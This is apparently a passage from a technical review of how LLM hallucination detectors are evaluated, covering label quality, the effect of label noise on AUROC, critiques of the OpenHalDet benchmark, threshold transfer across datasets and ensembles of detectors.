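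Uncertainty measures miss errors that a model would repeat if asked again, whether it learned a falsehood in training or follows a misleading association despite having learned the correct answer. Outside evidence or a trained probe can catch some of these errors. Simhi and colleagues compared ways of getting a model to withhold wrong answers. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors overall but much less well on confident errors. Probes did only slightly worse on confident errors, and training them on extra examples of these errors improved them by a few points.

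A system might save computation by checking only its uncertain answers against a document. This would catch many guesses, but every confident error would reach the user unchecked.

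## Can the labels used to score detectors be trusted?

AUROC, PRR and F1 are only as reliable as the labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. Researchers get these labels from word overlap with a reference answer, an LLM judge that sees the reference, automatic search, or human annotators.

### Four sources of labels

Measuring word overlap takes almost no compute. Exact match accepts only answers identical to the reference, so for the question about Sibelius's symphonies it accepts "seven" and rejects "seven symphonies". ROUGE-L, which is less strict, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. Researchers usually combine the two into an F1 score and accept the answer if the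 score reaches a threshold.

ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, can label true answers as hallucinations. If the reference is "seven", the answer "Jean Sibelius composed seven symphonies in total" has one matching word out of seven, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.25. At a threshold of 0.3, this answer counts as a hallucination, as does any answer of six or more words when the reference is a single word. ROUGE-L can also label false answers as correct. If the reference for Sibelius's date of birth is "8 December 1865", the answer "8 December 1856" matches two of three words and has an F1 of 0.67.

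An LLM judge uses the question to decide whether the answer agrees with the reference. It can find "seven" in a long sentence and notice a wrong year. Automatic search needs no reference. SAFE uses this method and supplied the labels for the biographies in the TruthTorchLM experiments. Human annotators can work from a reference answer or a document, and researchers use the annotators' labels to check the other three sources.

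Many of these checks report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators on the same scale. The next table combines results from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* with those from the test by Obeso and colleagues in which Claude labelled entities after searching the web.

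| Source of labels | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 200 short answers | kappa of 0.14 with human labels |
| LLM judge with reference | the same 200 answers | kappa of 0.72 with human labels |
| Claude with web search | 50 entities from long answers | 84% agreement with one annotator |
| Human annotators | the same 200 short answers | kappa of 0.80 with each other |
| Human annotators | answers checked against supplied information, three tasks | kappa of 0.39 to 0.55 with each other |
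| Human annotators, each alone | sentences checked against long documents | 77% accuracy |

Mistral 7B wrote the 200 short answers to NQ-Open questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The following counts fit the published precision and recall. The annotators found 70 answers wrong. The judge marked 91 as wrong, including 67 of those 70. ROUGE-L marked 167 as wrong, also including 67 of the 70, so it rejected 100 of the 130 answers that the annotators accepted. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so both would probably match human labels more often in a random sample.

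A label can match human judgment and still be wrong. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four annotators compare each of 450 answers with a reference, and told them to ignore their own knowledge and look nothing up. If a reference is outdated, careful annotators and a careful judge will agree on the wrong label.

### Random label errors

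Suppose a test contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 10% of the labels flip at random, and a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85. AUROC compares an answer labelled wrong with one labelled right. In any such pair, both labels are correct, only one is, or neither is.

- Both labels are correct in 81% of pairs, and the detector orders 85% of these correctly.
- One label is wrong in 18% of pairs. The two answers are then both right or both wrong, so the detector succeeds half the time.
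- Both labels are wrong in 1% of pairs. A correct ordering now counts as a mistake, so the success rate is 15%.

0.81 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.78

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give this as a formula, with p for the share of flipped labels:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

Even a perfect detector would score only 0.90 on this test. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74, so the two would stay in the same order, but the gap between them would shrink from 0.20 to 0.16.

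The loss is larger when errors are rare. A derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 10% of all labels flip. Then 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones are labelled wrong, so b is 0.5, a is 0.99, and the detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.67. Random errors still don't favour any detector if the test is large enough for chance differences to average out.

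### Errors that depend on answer length

Label errors do more harm when they follow the same pattern as a detector. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are short and 50 are long, and half of each group are wrong. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.80 regardless of length. Detector B flags every long answer, which is useless here. A labelling method grades the short answers correctly but rejects every long one, as ROUGE-L does with one-word references, so it mislabels the 25 long answers that are correct.

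| Labels | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25 errors at random | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 25 errors, all on long answers that are right | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In the last row, every answer labelled right is short, and 50 of the 75 labelled wrong are long. Detector B therefore orders two-thirds of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so it scores higher than a detector that actually finds errors.

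Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They ran eight uncertainty methods on four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters, then scored the same results using seven labelling methods. The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the labels. Two baselines that only measured answer length did well when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when LLM judges supplied the labels.

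MSP gained most clearly from this. It penalises long answers, as does ROUGE-L's F1, so the two agree partly because of length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated MSP's rank in the 2023 paper that introduced LM-Polygraph. The later LM-Polygraph benchmark, in which MSP tied for first place on question answering, is less open to this objection because it used AlignScore, whose output did not depend on answer length in Santilli and colleagues' tests.

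Other features can have the same effect. Santilli and colleagues mention rare words, which may raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce overlap with the reference. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a simple measure of text similarity reached nearly perfect detection scores on widely used datasets without any access to the generator, and traces this to how the datasets were built. Detectors can therefore score well on a benchmark by using superficial features of the text, even if the benchmark isn't graded with ROUGE.

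### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much detectors' scores depend on using ROUGE to label answers. It scored six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, first against ROUGE-L labels and then against labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how varied the generator's hidden states are, and LN-entropy is an entropy score corrected for length.

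| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| LN-entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Semantic entropy ranks first for both Llama and Mistral when the judge labels the answers, but with ROUGE-L labels, eRank ranks first for Llama and EigenScore for Mistral. Both eRank and EigenScore correlate strongly with answer length (0.76 to 0.89).

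The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. AUROC there fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a 31% drop. The paper gets 45.9% by dividing the difference by the lower score instead of the higher one. Three of the six averages for Llama rose, although the paper concludes that all methods drop steeply. The change in ranking is better supported than a general claim that ROUGE inflates scores.

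In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. With four repetitions, AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length still predicted errors to some degree under the judge. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, above every detector in the table except semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with the other study, where the length baselines came last. The prompts may explain the difference, since Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Another possible reason is that *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, and refusals are usually longer than one-word answers.

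### Choosing labels that favour a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far a researcher could raise a score's rank just by choosing the labels. They tested 14 scores, two of which were answer lengths. For each score, they looked for the labelling method and settings that made it look best, and counted how often it finished in the top three on question-answering tests. They compared this with a reference that averages results over several LLM judges.

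| Score | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

Published studies have used ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, so a researcher who tries several and keeps the most plausible-looking result can give a method this advantage by accident. The reference in this experiment also comes from language-model judges, which can share mistakes, so the gains are relative to their judgments.

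Relying on one judge adds uncertainty, because its verdict can change with the prompt, the model or random sampling. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC reached 0.04 with a single judge, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.08 either way. The gaps between leading methods are often much smaller. Part of this variation shifts all methods' scores together, so it affects comparisons less than individual scores. They propose computing AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

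### How OpenHalDet labels its answers

OpenHalDet, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets that include quiz questions, summaries, code and tool calls. A single judge, GPT-4o-mini, labels the answers in every dataset. It receives the question, any context, a list of acceptable answers and, where the dataset has them, known wrong answers. It then writes a one-sentence justification and chooses "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". The three examples in its prompt are all factual questions.

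The appendix on annotation describes a fixed output format, deterministic decoding and retries after failures. These make the labels consistent and easy to process, but the appendix reports no comparison with human labels, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels aren't human-certified. Their confidence intervals don't account for label errors, because they are computed by resampling the test answers with the labels fixed. Even the RAGTruth part relies on GPT-4o-mini for its labels, because the benchmark's generators wrote new answers to RAGTruth's prompts and the original human labels apply only to the old answers.

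Relying on a judge for labels is hardest to defend for code. OpenHalDet takes its programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP, which both come with tests. One of its prompts even requires the generated code to pass the tests provided, but the annotation procedure doesn't run them. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and the reference adds up `range(1, n+1)`. A program that adds up `range(1, n)` looks almost identical but is wrong, while the formula `n*(n+1)//2` looks quite different and is correct. A single test with n = 3 can tell them apart, because the first returns 3 and the second returns 6, but a judge has to work out what each program does.

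Li and colleagues say they used a single judge to get comparable labels across different tasks. But the judge may be much more accurate on quiz answers than on programs, so using it for every task doesn't make the labels equally reliable. Running generated code safely also takes extra engineering, which may have been another reason to use a judge. Tests can miss bugs too, but Ielanskyi and colleagues used them to label code for scoring detectors. Wrong labels would matter particularly on HumanEval, where the test set has only 33 answers. If ten of those answers are incorrect, each incorrect answer is in a tenth of the pairs that determine AUROC. A program could also have graded the multiple-choice questions exactly, by comparing letters.

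OpenHalDet leaves abstentions out of its scores, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. Suppose a generator answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. The error rate is 37.5% under the first rule and 50% under the second. If the generator declines a question in every repeated sample, semantic entropy is 0, so under the second rule the refusal counts as a confident error that the detector missed. The first rule avoids this, but it tests each generator only on the questions it answered, so the set of questions differs between generators.

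### Audits of human labels

RAGTruth's labeling was careful by the standards of the field. According to *RAGTruth* (2024), the annotators had degrees in English, communications or related subjects and earned $25 an hour. Two of them marked each answer independently, and a third review followed when they differed considerably.

RAGTruth's original annotators missed some errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compares their labels with a refined version, RAGTruth-Enhance, and finds 1,546 answers where the two differ. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked nothing. One source text reported that an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Numerical and logical errors like this account for 25% of the 3,540 spans added in the refined version. Another 56% are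 generalisations that go beyond the source or inferences stated as fact. Whether those count as hallucinations depends on how strict the annotator is, so the new labels partly reflect a stricter standard.

Long documents are harder to label. The annotators in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* were 77% accurate individually after two rounds of training, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have been at least 92% accurate when they agreed, so both annotators probably made the same mistake on some sentences. With 23% of labels wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.69 on a balanced test.

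Language models seem to make the opposite mistake on this kind of material. *LEMON* (2026) uses RAGTruth's human labels for three models and has Qwen2.5-32B mark the hallucinated spans for three newer ones. An audit of 90 of Qwen's labelled answers found that it mostly marked too much, with few clear misses. If people miss errors and Qwen marks too many, the comparison will overstate how much the newer models hallucinate relative to the older ones.

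Some label checks are less informative than others. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), people gave existing span labels an average rating of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. They saw the labels first and had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may have accepted labels they wouldn't have made themselves. An average rating also can't be converted into an error rate for the noise formula.

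### The case for LLM judges

Human labels apply only to the answers that people labelled, so testing a new generator requires new labels. An LLM judge can label thousands of answers at a manageable cost. Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for PsiloQA cost $535, and that hand-labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost about $3,000. The second figure is a rough guess and the datasets differ in size, so these totals can't be used to compare the cost per answer.

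LLM judges also do well on short answers with a reference, the task that most uncertainty studies use. Their agreement with human labels (kappa 0.72) is close to the agreement between people (0.80), even on answers chosen for disagreement. Santilli and colleagues found that LLM judges were the least affected by length of all the methods they tested.

Santilli and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human labels before using it on a new task or dataset. On COLLIE, a dataset of texts that must meet formal constraints, only the largest judges, given a specially adapted prompt, ranked uncertainty methods in roughly the same order as exact checks did. Comparing an answer with a reference is misleading there because two texts can satisfy the same constraints and have nothing else in common.

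They also warn against using the same model as both detector and judge. If a model has wrongly learned that Sibelius finished his last symphony in 1926, it may mark that date correct as the detector, then do so again as the judge if it doesn't follow the reference closely. The detector's mistake then counts as a success. Using judges from several model families reduces this risk, although models trained on similar text can still make the same factual errors.

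## Do detector rankings carry over to other tasks and models?

A developer can rely on a leaderboard to choose a detector only if the top method also does well on the developer's own tasks and models. *Chainpoll* (2023), which introduced a detector and four new test datasets, argued that many earlier benchmarks were too easy, too unrealistic or too narrow to predict which detectors would work in practice. On this view, developers have to test detectors again for each use.

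Agnimo and colleagues' comparison of 46 uncertainty estimators supports that position, since the ranking on one task barely predicted the ranking on another. But it covered only uncertainty methods, and its three generators date from 2023. OpenHalDet also covers trained probes and uses newer generators and many more tasks.

### How OpenHalDet works

Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet because earlier papers had tested their detectors under conditions too different to compare. SelfCheckGPT's developers, for example, used biographies by GPT-3, while SAPLMA's used short true and false statements. OpenHalDet puts 16 detectors through the same procedure on 17 datasets:

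1. Software converts each dataset to a common format, with separate fields for the instruction, context, question and reference answers.
2. The generator writes one main answer, which the detectors will score, and five more samples at random.
3. The software stores the texts, the token probabilities and the hidden states.
4. GPT-4o-mini labels the main answers as right or wrong, and the software leaves out refusals.
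5. The software puts 60% of the answers in a training set, 20% in a validation set and 20% in a test set, with the same share of wrong answers in each.
6. Each detector reads the stored signals that its access level allows.

Every detector scores the same answers, and every sampling method uses the same five samples. The four main generators are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Li and colleagues also ran Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets.

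### Winners by task and generator

The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each kind of task. The question answering result is an average over eight datasets, the mathematics and code results are averages over two each, and each other row uses one dataset. Self-evaluation is OpenHalDet's version of P(True), and LN-entropy computes a score from the probabilities of the sampled answers.

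| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM, 0.820 | MIND, 0.784 | SAPLMA, 0.809 | MIND, 0.783 |
| Answers from retrieved text | PRISM, 0.802 | SAPLMA, 0.703 | MIND, 0.792 | MIND, 0.837 |
| Summaries | PRISM, 0.677 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.700 | MIND, 0.674 | PRISM, 0.665 |
| Mathematics | MIND, 0.841 | MIND, 0.790 | Self-evaluation, 0.773 | LN-entropy, 0.825 |
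| Science | PRISM, 0.805 | MIND, 0.810 | MIND, 0.794 | MIND, 0.806 |
| Code | EigenScore, 0.721 | Self-evaluation, 0.774 | Self-evaluation, 0.645 | Semantic entropy probe, 0.694 |
| Tool use | SAPLMA, 0.932 | MIND, 0.880 | SAPLMA, 0.898 | SAPLMA, 0.880 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | SelfCheckGPT, 0.738 | SAR, 0.803 | MIND, 0.721 | MIND, 0.752 |

Nine detectors rank first at least once, so no single method is best everywhere. A detector can also be excellent on one task and weak on another. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA has an AUROC of 0.932 for tool calls but only 0.666 for summaries. Semantic entropy has 0.625 for question answering but 0.509 for mathematics, which is barely better than guessing.

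A leaderboard of this kind can still suggest a sensible first detector to try. Trained probes win 24 of the 32 comparisons. Averaged over all 17 datasets, SAPLMA and MIND beat every detector that needs no training, on all four generators. Using MIND for everything would have given an AUROC 0.03 below the winner's on average, but 0.15 below in the two worst cases. A developer would therefore still have to check how well the suggested detector works on their own task and model.

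### More access or more labels?

Li and colleagues conclude that more access to the generator raises the best achievable score but does not make good results reliable. For each access level, the table shows the best detector and the average of all detectors over the 17 datasets.

| Access | Llama 3.1 8B, best / average | Llama 3.2 3B, best / average | Qwen3 8B, best / average | Qwen3 14B, best / average |
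|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.719 / 0.676 | 0.693 / 0.661 | 0.625 / 0.606 | 0.627 / 0.618 |
| Grey-box | 0.732 / 0.678 | 0.684 / 0.665 | 0.718 / 0.646 | 0.706 / 0.652 |
| White-box | 0.784 / 0.691 | 0.755 / 0.659 | 0.757 / 0.650 | 0.757 / 0.658 |

The numbers fit this conclusion, but access isn't the only difference between the groups. The leading white-box detectors all learn from labelled answers, while none of the black-box or grey-box detectors does. EigenScore, which reads hidden states without any training, averages 0.61 to 0.65 and loses to perplexity on all four generators. To separate the value of hidden states from the value of labels, the benchmark would need a trained grey-box detector such as LARS. (Labels don't guarantee success either. ICR Probe, which learns from the way hidden states change between layers, averages only about 0.59.)

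OpenHalDet also trains semantic entropy probes and MIND on labels from GPT-4o-mini, although their developers designed both to work without labelled answers. Li and colleagues made this change because MIND's method of generating labels doesn't suit code or tool calls. MIND's many wins therefore come from a version that needs labelled answers for every task.

These probes also learn from the same dataset they are tested on. For TriviaQA and Llama 3.2 3B, the test set has 1,964 answers, so the split provides nearly 5,900 for training. The results show that a developer who retrains MIND for each task will usually get a good detector, but not that a probe trained on one task will work on another. The earlier experiments with LARS suggest that it often won't. OpenHalDet includes none of the three tests of this that *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination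 Detection* (2024) distinguishes, which use answers from a new generator, a new pattern of error, and a new task.

A side experiment suggests how much the labels matter. To measure resource use, Li and colleagues reran the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with at most 100 questions from each of four datasets, leaving about 60 answers per dataset to train the probes. The AUROC values in the resource-use table probably come from these small runs, because they differ so much from the main results.

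| Detector | Full datasets | At most 100 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.725 | 0.583 |
| MIND | 0.725 | 0.629 |
| SAR | 0.704 | 0.848 |
| Perplexity | 0.673 | 0.773 |

The first column averages the main results for the same four datasets. With few labels, both probes lose their lead and fall well below perplexity. Each small test set has only about 20 answers, so the exact values are unreliable, but a developer with 60 labelled answers shouldn't expect the ranking from the full benchmark to hold.

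### Why no score falls below 0.5

A detector that guesses has an AUROC slightly below 0.5 about half the time. Yet in OpenHalDet, no detector scores below 0.5 on any dataset. The paper's appendices explain why. For detectors whose scores may point in different directions on different tasks, Li and colleagues apply a common rule for choosing the direction, and they fix it on the full test set. The published numbers look like the result of replacing each AUROC below 0.5 with its mirror image:

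reported AUROC = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

OpenHalDet's rule makes weak detectors look better than they are. Agnimo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.25 for perplexity on questions about invented things, which the rule would turn into an apparently successful 0.75. A developer could get the same benefit only by learning from labelled answers that high confidence on this task suggests a hallucination.

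Even pure guessing gains from the rule if the test set is small. HumanEval has 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and the published scores fit a division into groups of 10 and 23. The standard deviation of a guesser's AUROC is then

σ = √((10 + 23 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 23)) = 0.11

A random guesser's score differs from 0.5 by about 0.8σ, or 0.09, on average. If every deviation counts as positive, its expected score is about 0.59. This rule hardly affects the best detectors, which score well above 0.5 on most datasets, but it raises the scores of weaker detectors and therefore the averages for each access level.

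### Small test sets and odd results

Li and colleagues report confidence intervals for ten detectors on seven datasets, again with Llama 3.2 3B. MIND's 95% interval runs from 0.846 to 0.876 on TriviaQA, but from 0.448 to 0.865 on HumanEval, where SAPLMA's runs from 0.561 to 0.944. The HumanEval intervals are too wide to rank the detectors. But the overall average gives every dataset the same weight, so one HumanEval answer counts as much as about 60 TriviaQA answers. Li and colleagues used a single random seed, so the intervals leave out variation from new samples or retrained probes. They also don't show whether one detector beats another.

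Some test sets may be even smaller. HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, has 996 test answers with Llama 3.2 3B. With Qwen3 8B, every score on the same dataset is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests only 64 or 128 pairs of right and wrong answers. Eight right answers and eight wrong ones would make 64 pairs.

Two other patterns in the results are reasons to check the code. HaloScope, which trains a classifier on provisional labels derived from hidden states, has identical scores for the two Llama models on nine datasets. The models wrote different answers, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. With Qwen3 8B, LN-entropy and perplexity have identical scores on 13 of the 17 datasets. If the probabilities of the samples are missing, the software computes LN-entropy from the main answer alone, which ranks the answers in the same order as perplexity. This probably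 happened on those 13 datasets.

The implementation may also explain why semantic entropy does so badly in OpenHalDet. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy beat perplexity on answers from Llama 3.1 8B when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. In OpenHalDet, with the same generator and judge, semantic entropy scores 0.625 on question answering, while perplexity scores 0.760. The datasets and prompts differ, but so does the calculation. OpenHalDet weights each sample by the probability of its whole text, and its description mentions no correction for length. Suppose two samples of a long mathematical solution have log probabilities of −40 and −50. The first gets e^10, or about 22,000, times as much weight as the second, so the entropy is almost zero even if the two solutions reach different answers. A leaderboard result for semantic entropy therefore applies to one implementation, and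 another could rank differently.

### What the evidence costs

The timing experiment used a single data-centre GPU. The times below are for up to 100 questions and include obtaining the detector's inputs.

| Detector | Seconds | Extra tokens generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 3 |
| MIND | 84.3 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 68 |
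| LN-entropy | 435.3 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 224 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | 444.0 | 224 |

Generating the samples takes nearly all the time in the last three rows. Comparing them for semantic entropy takes only about 0.07 seconds per question. The paper's table lists SAR at 5.1 seconds, but SAR uses the same five samples, so this figure seems to leave out the time to generate them.

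The measurements probably exaggerate the delay a user would notice. Generating 224 tokens in a little over four seconds is slow for such a small model on this hardware, and a server that generates the five samples in parallel would finish sooner. The number of extra tokens is a better measure of the overhead, because online services that charge by the token charge for every sample, however fast it arrives.

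### Document-grounded checks in HalluMix

OpenHalDet doesn't include a document-grounded checker, although several of its datasets provide a source text that MiniCheck or a similar model could use. Developers therefore can't use its results to choose between checking an answer against the document and measuring the generator's uncertainty.

In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of detector that OpenHalDet leaves out. They ran seven open and commercial systems on 6,500 examples from question answering, summarisation and entailment datasets. To make the examples more like those in real use, they added irrelevant documents, shuffled the context and didn't require every example to contain a question. Quotient Detections came first, with an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.84. The researchers' own company makes it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

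Quotient AI, which released HalluMix, reports that some detectors did well on short examples but even the best struggled with long texts and with evidence spread over several documents. A detector that does best on short passages may therefore be a poor choice for contracts or case files. OpenHalDet and HalluMix have no detector in common, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar questions

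A detector can keep its rank on a new task and still fail there. Kang and colleagues note that an uncertainty score becomes a yes-or-no detector only when someone chooses a threshold. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They chose thresholds for 19 methods using 500 labelled answers, then applied them to 1,000 new answers.

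Suppose a developer wants to catch 90% of wrong answers and picks the threshold that achieves this on the first set. If it catches only 65% on the new set, the error is 0.25. Bakman and colleagues average this error over all targets r* from 0 to 1, where r is the share of wrong answers actually caught:

average recall error = average of |r* − r|

The table gives the errors on TriviaQA with thresholds taken from TriviaQA itself, NaturalQA (another set of factual questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic problems). A threshold that flagged everything would have an error of 0.5.

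| Method | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, NaturalQA | Llama, GSM8K | GPT, TriviaQA | GPT, NaturalQA | GPT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | – | – | – |
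| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

The generators are Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. With Llama, most methods came close to their targets when the threshold was set on the same dataset. When it was set on arithmetic data, many were much less accurate, but eccentricity, semantic entropy and MARS still came close.

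A detector can rank answers well and still have a threshold that works poorly on another dataset. LARS had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA when Yaldiz and colleagues compared detectors for these two generators, but its threshold error there for GPT-4o-mini rises from 0.048 to 0.289 when the threshold comes from arithmetic. When a TriviaQA threshold is used on arithmetic, the error is 0.395, close to the error from flagging every answer. The training data for LARS included all three datasets, so unfamiliar questions can't explain these errors. Stated confidence does badly with Llama even when the dataset stays the same, probably because the model repeats a few round numbers. If it gives half of its wrong answers a confidence of 90, a threshold has to flag all of those or none.

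### Changes to the prompt

Bakman and colleagues also measured PRR with altered prompts. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the conversation made little difference to most methods, but it did affect the attention score. One or two typos in the question also did little harm.

Instructions to sound confident reduced the detectors' performance more. For Llama, the researchers told the model to answer with conviction and avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, they used an automatic search to find the wording that most reduced the performance of three of the methods. Performance fell especially for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, while measures of agreement between samples held up better. The GPT-4o-mini prompt is a deliberate attack, so it overstates the risk in ordinary use. But the Llama prompt resembles instructions a company might well give its chatbot, and a developer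 who adds such a line should test the detector again.

The methods also had lower PRR on long answers than on short ones. Turning claims into questions, as TruthTorchLM does, was the best way to adapt the methods to long answers, and averaging over five questions per claim usually improved the result.

### Combining methods instead of choosing one

A developer who doesn't know which method will do best on a new task can combine several. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to put the scores from all their methods on a common scale, then merged them. The table gives PRR.

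| Combination | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree on calibrated scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

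The average of normalised scores beat the best single method in only one of the four columns and lost clearly on arithmetic with Llama, although Bakman and colleagues report that simple averaging can be very effective. The linear model, which learns a weight for each method, is the safer choice here because it matched or beat the best single method every time. The decision tree probably overfitted, because 100 answers are few for a model that can split them on so many scores.

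As in the UQLM tests, a developer couldn't have picked the best single method in advance, so comparing the ensembles with that method puts them at a disadvantage. But the ensembles include LARS and SAPLMA, which were trained on 18,000 and 13,000 labelled answers from these same sources. Without those two, the linear model on calibrated scores beat the best remaining method in three columns and fell just short in the fourth. Running every method also requires generating all the samples, rephrased questions and self-assessments, although a smaller combination might do nearly as well.

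### Frontier and reasoning models

OpenHalDet's generators are open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Bakman and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. None of these is a current frontier model. The Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but Li and colleagues don't report whether they turned on this feature. They list closed models, very long contexts and agents that work over many turns among the cases their results may not cover.

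Detectors are still needed for stronger models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 38.2% on the HalluHard benchmark, even with web search.

The detectors that rank highest on OpenHalDet need hidden states, so they can't run directly on a model that OpenAI offers only as a service. A probe on an open model could instead read the text that the closed model produced. Obeso and colleagues lost little accuracy with this approach, but they tested it on answers from open models.

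Grey-box methods need token probabilities, so whether a developer can use them depends on the provider's API. Bakman and colleagues could run most of their methods on GPT-4o-mini because its token probabilities were available. Newer models may not provide them, and a developer also needs to know whether the API returns the reasoning or only the final answer. If it returns only text, only black-box methods can be used. The best of these in OpenHalDet averaged 0.72 on Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.63 on the newer Qwen3 14B.

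Sampling would also take far more compute. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, five samples add 10,000 tokens, about 45 times as many as in OpenHalDet's compute experiment.

Researchers have tested frontier models more often as judges of other models' answers. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) presents a test set of question answering and dialogue summaries in four languages. Recent frontier models detected hallucinations well in question answering but much less well in summaries, and their results varied between languages. Hallucinations that affected a whole sentence were especially hard to detect. Good results on English questions are therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on summaries in another language.

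## What a shared benchmark would have to fix

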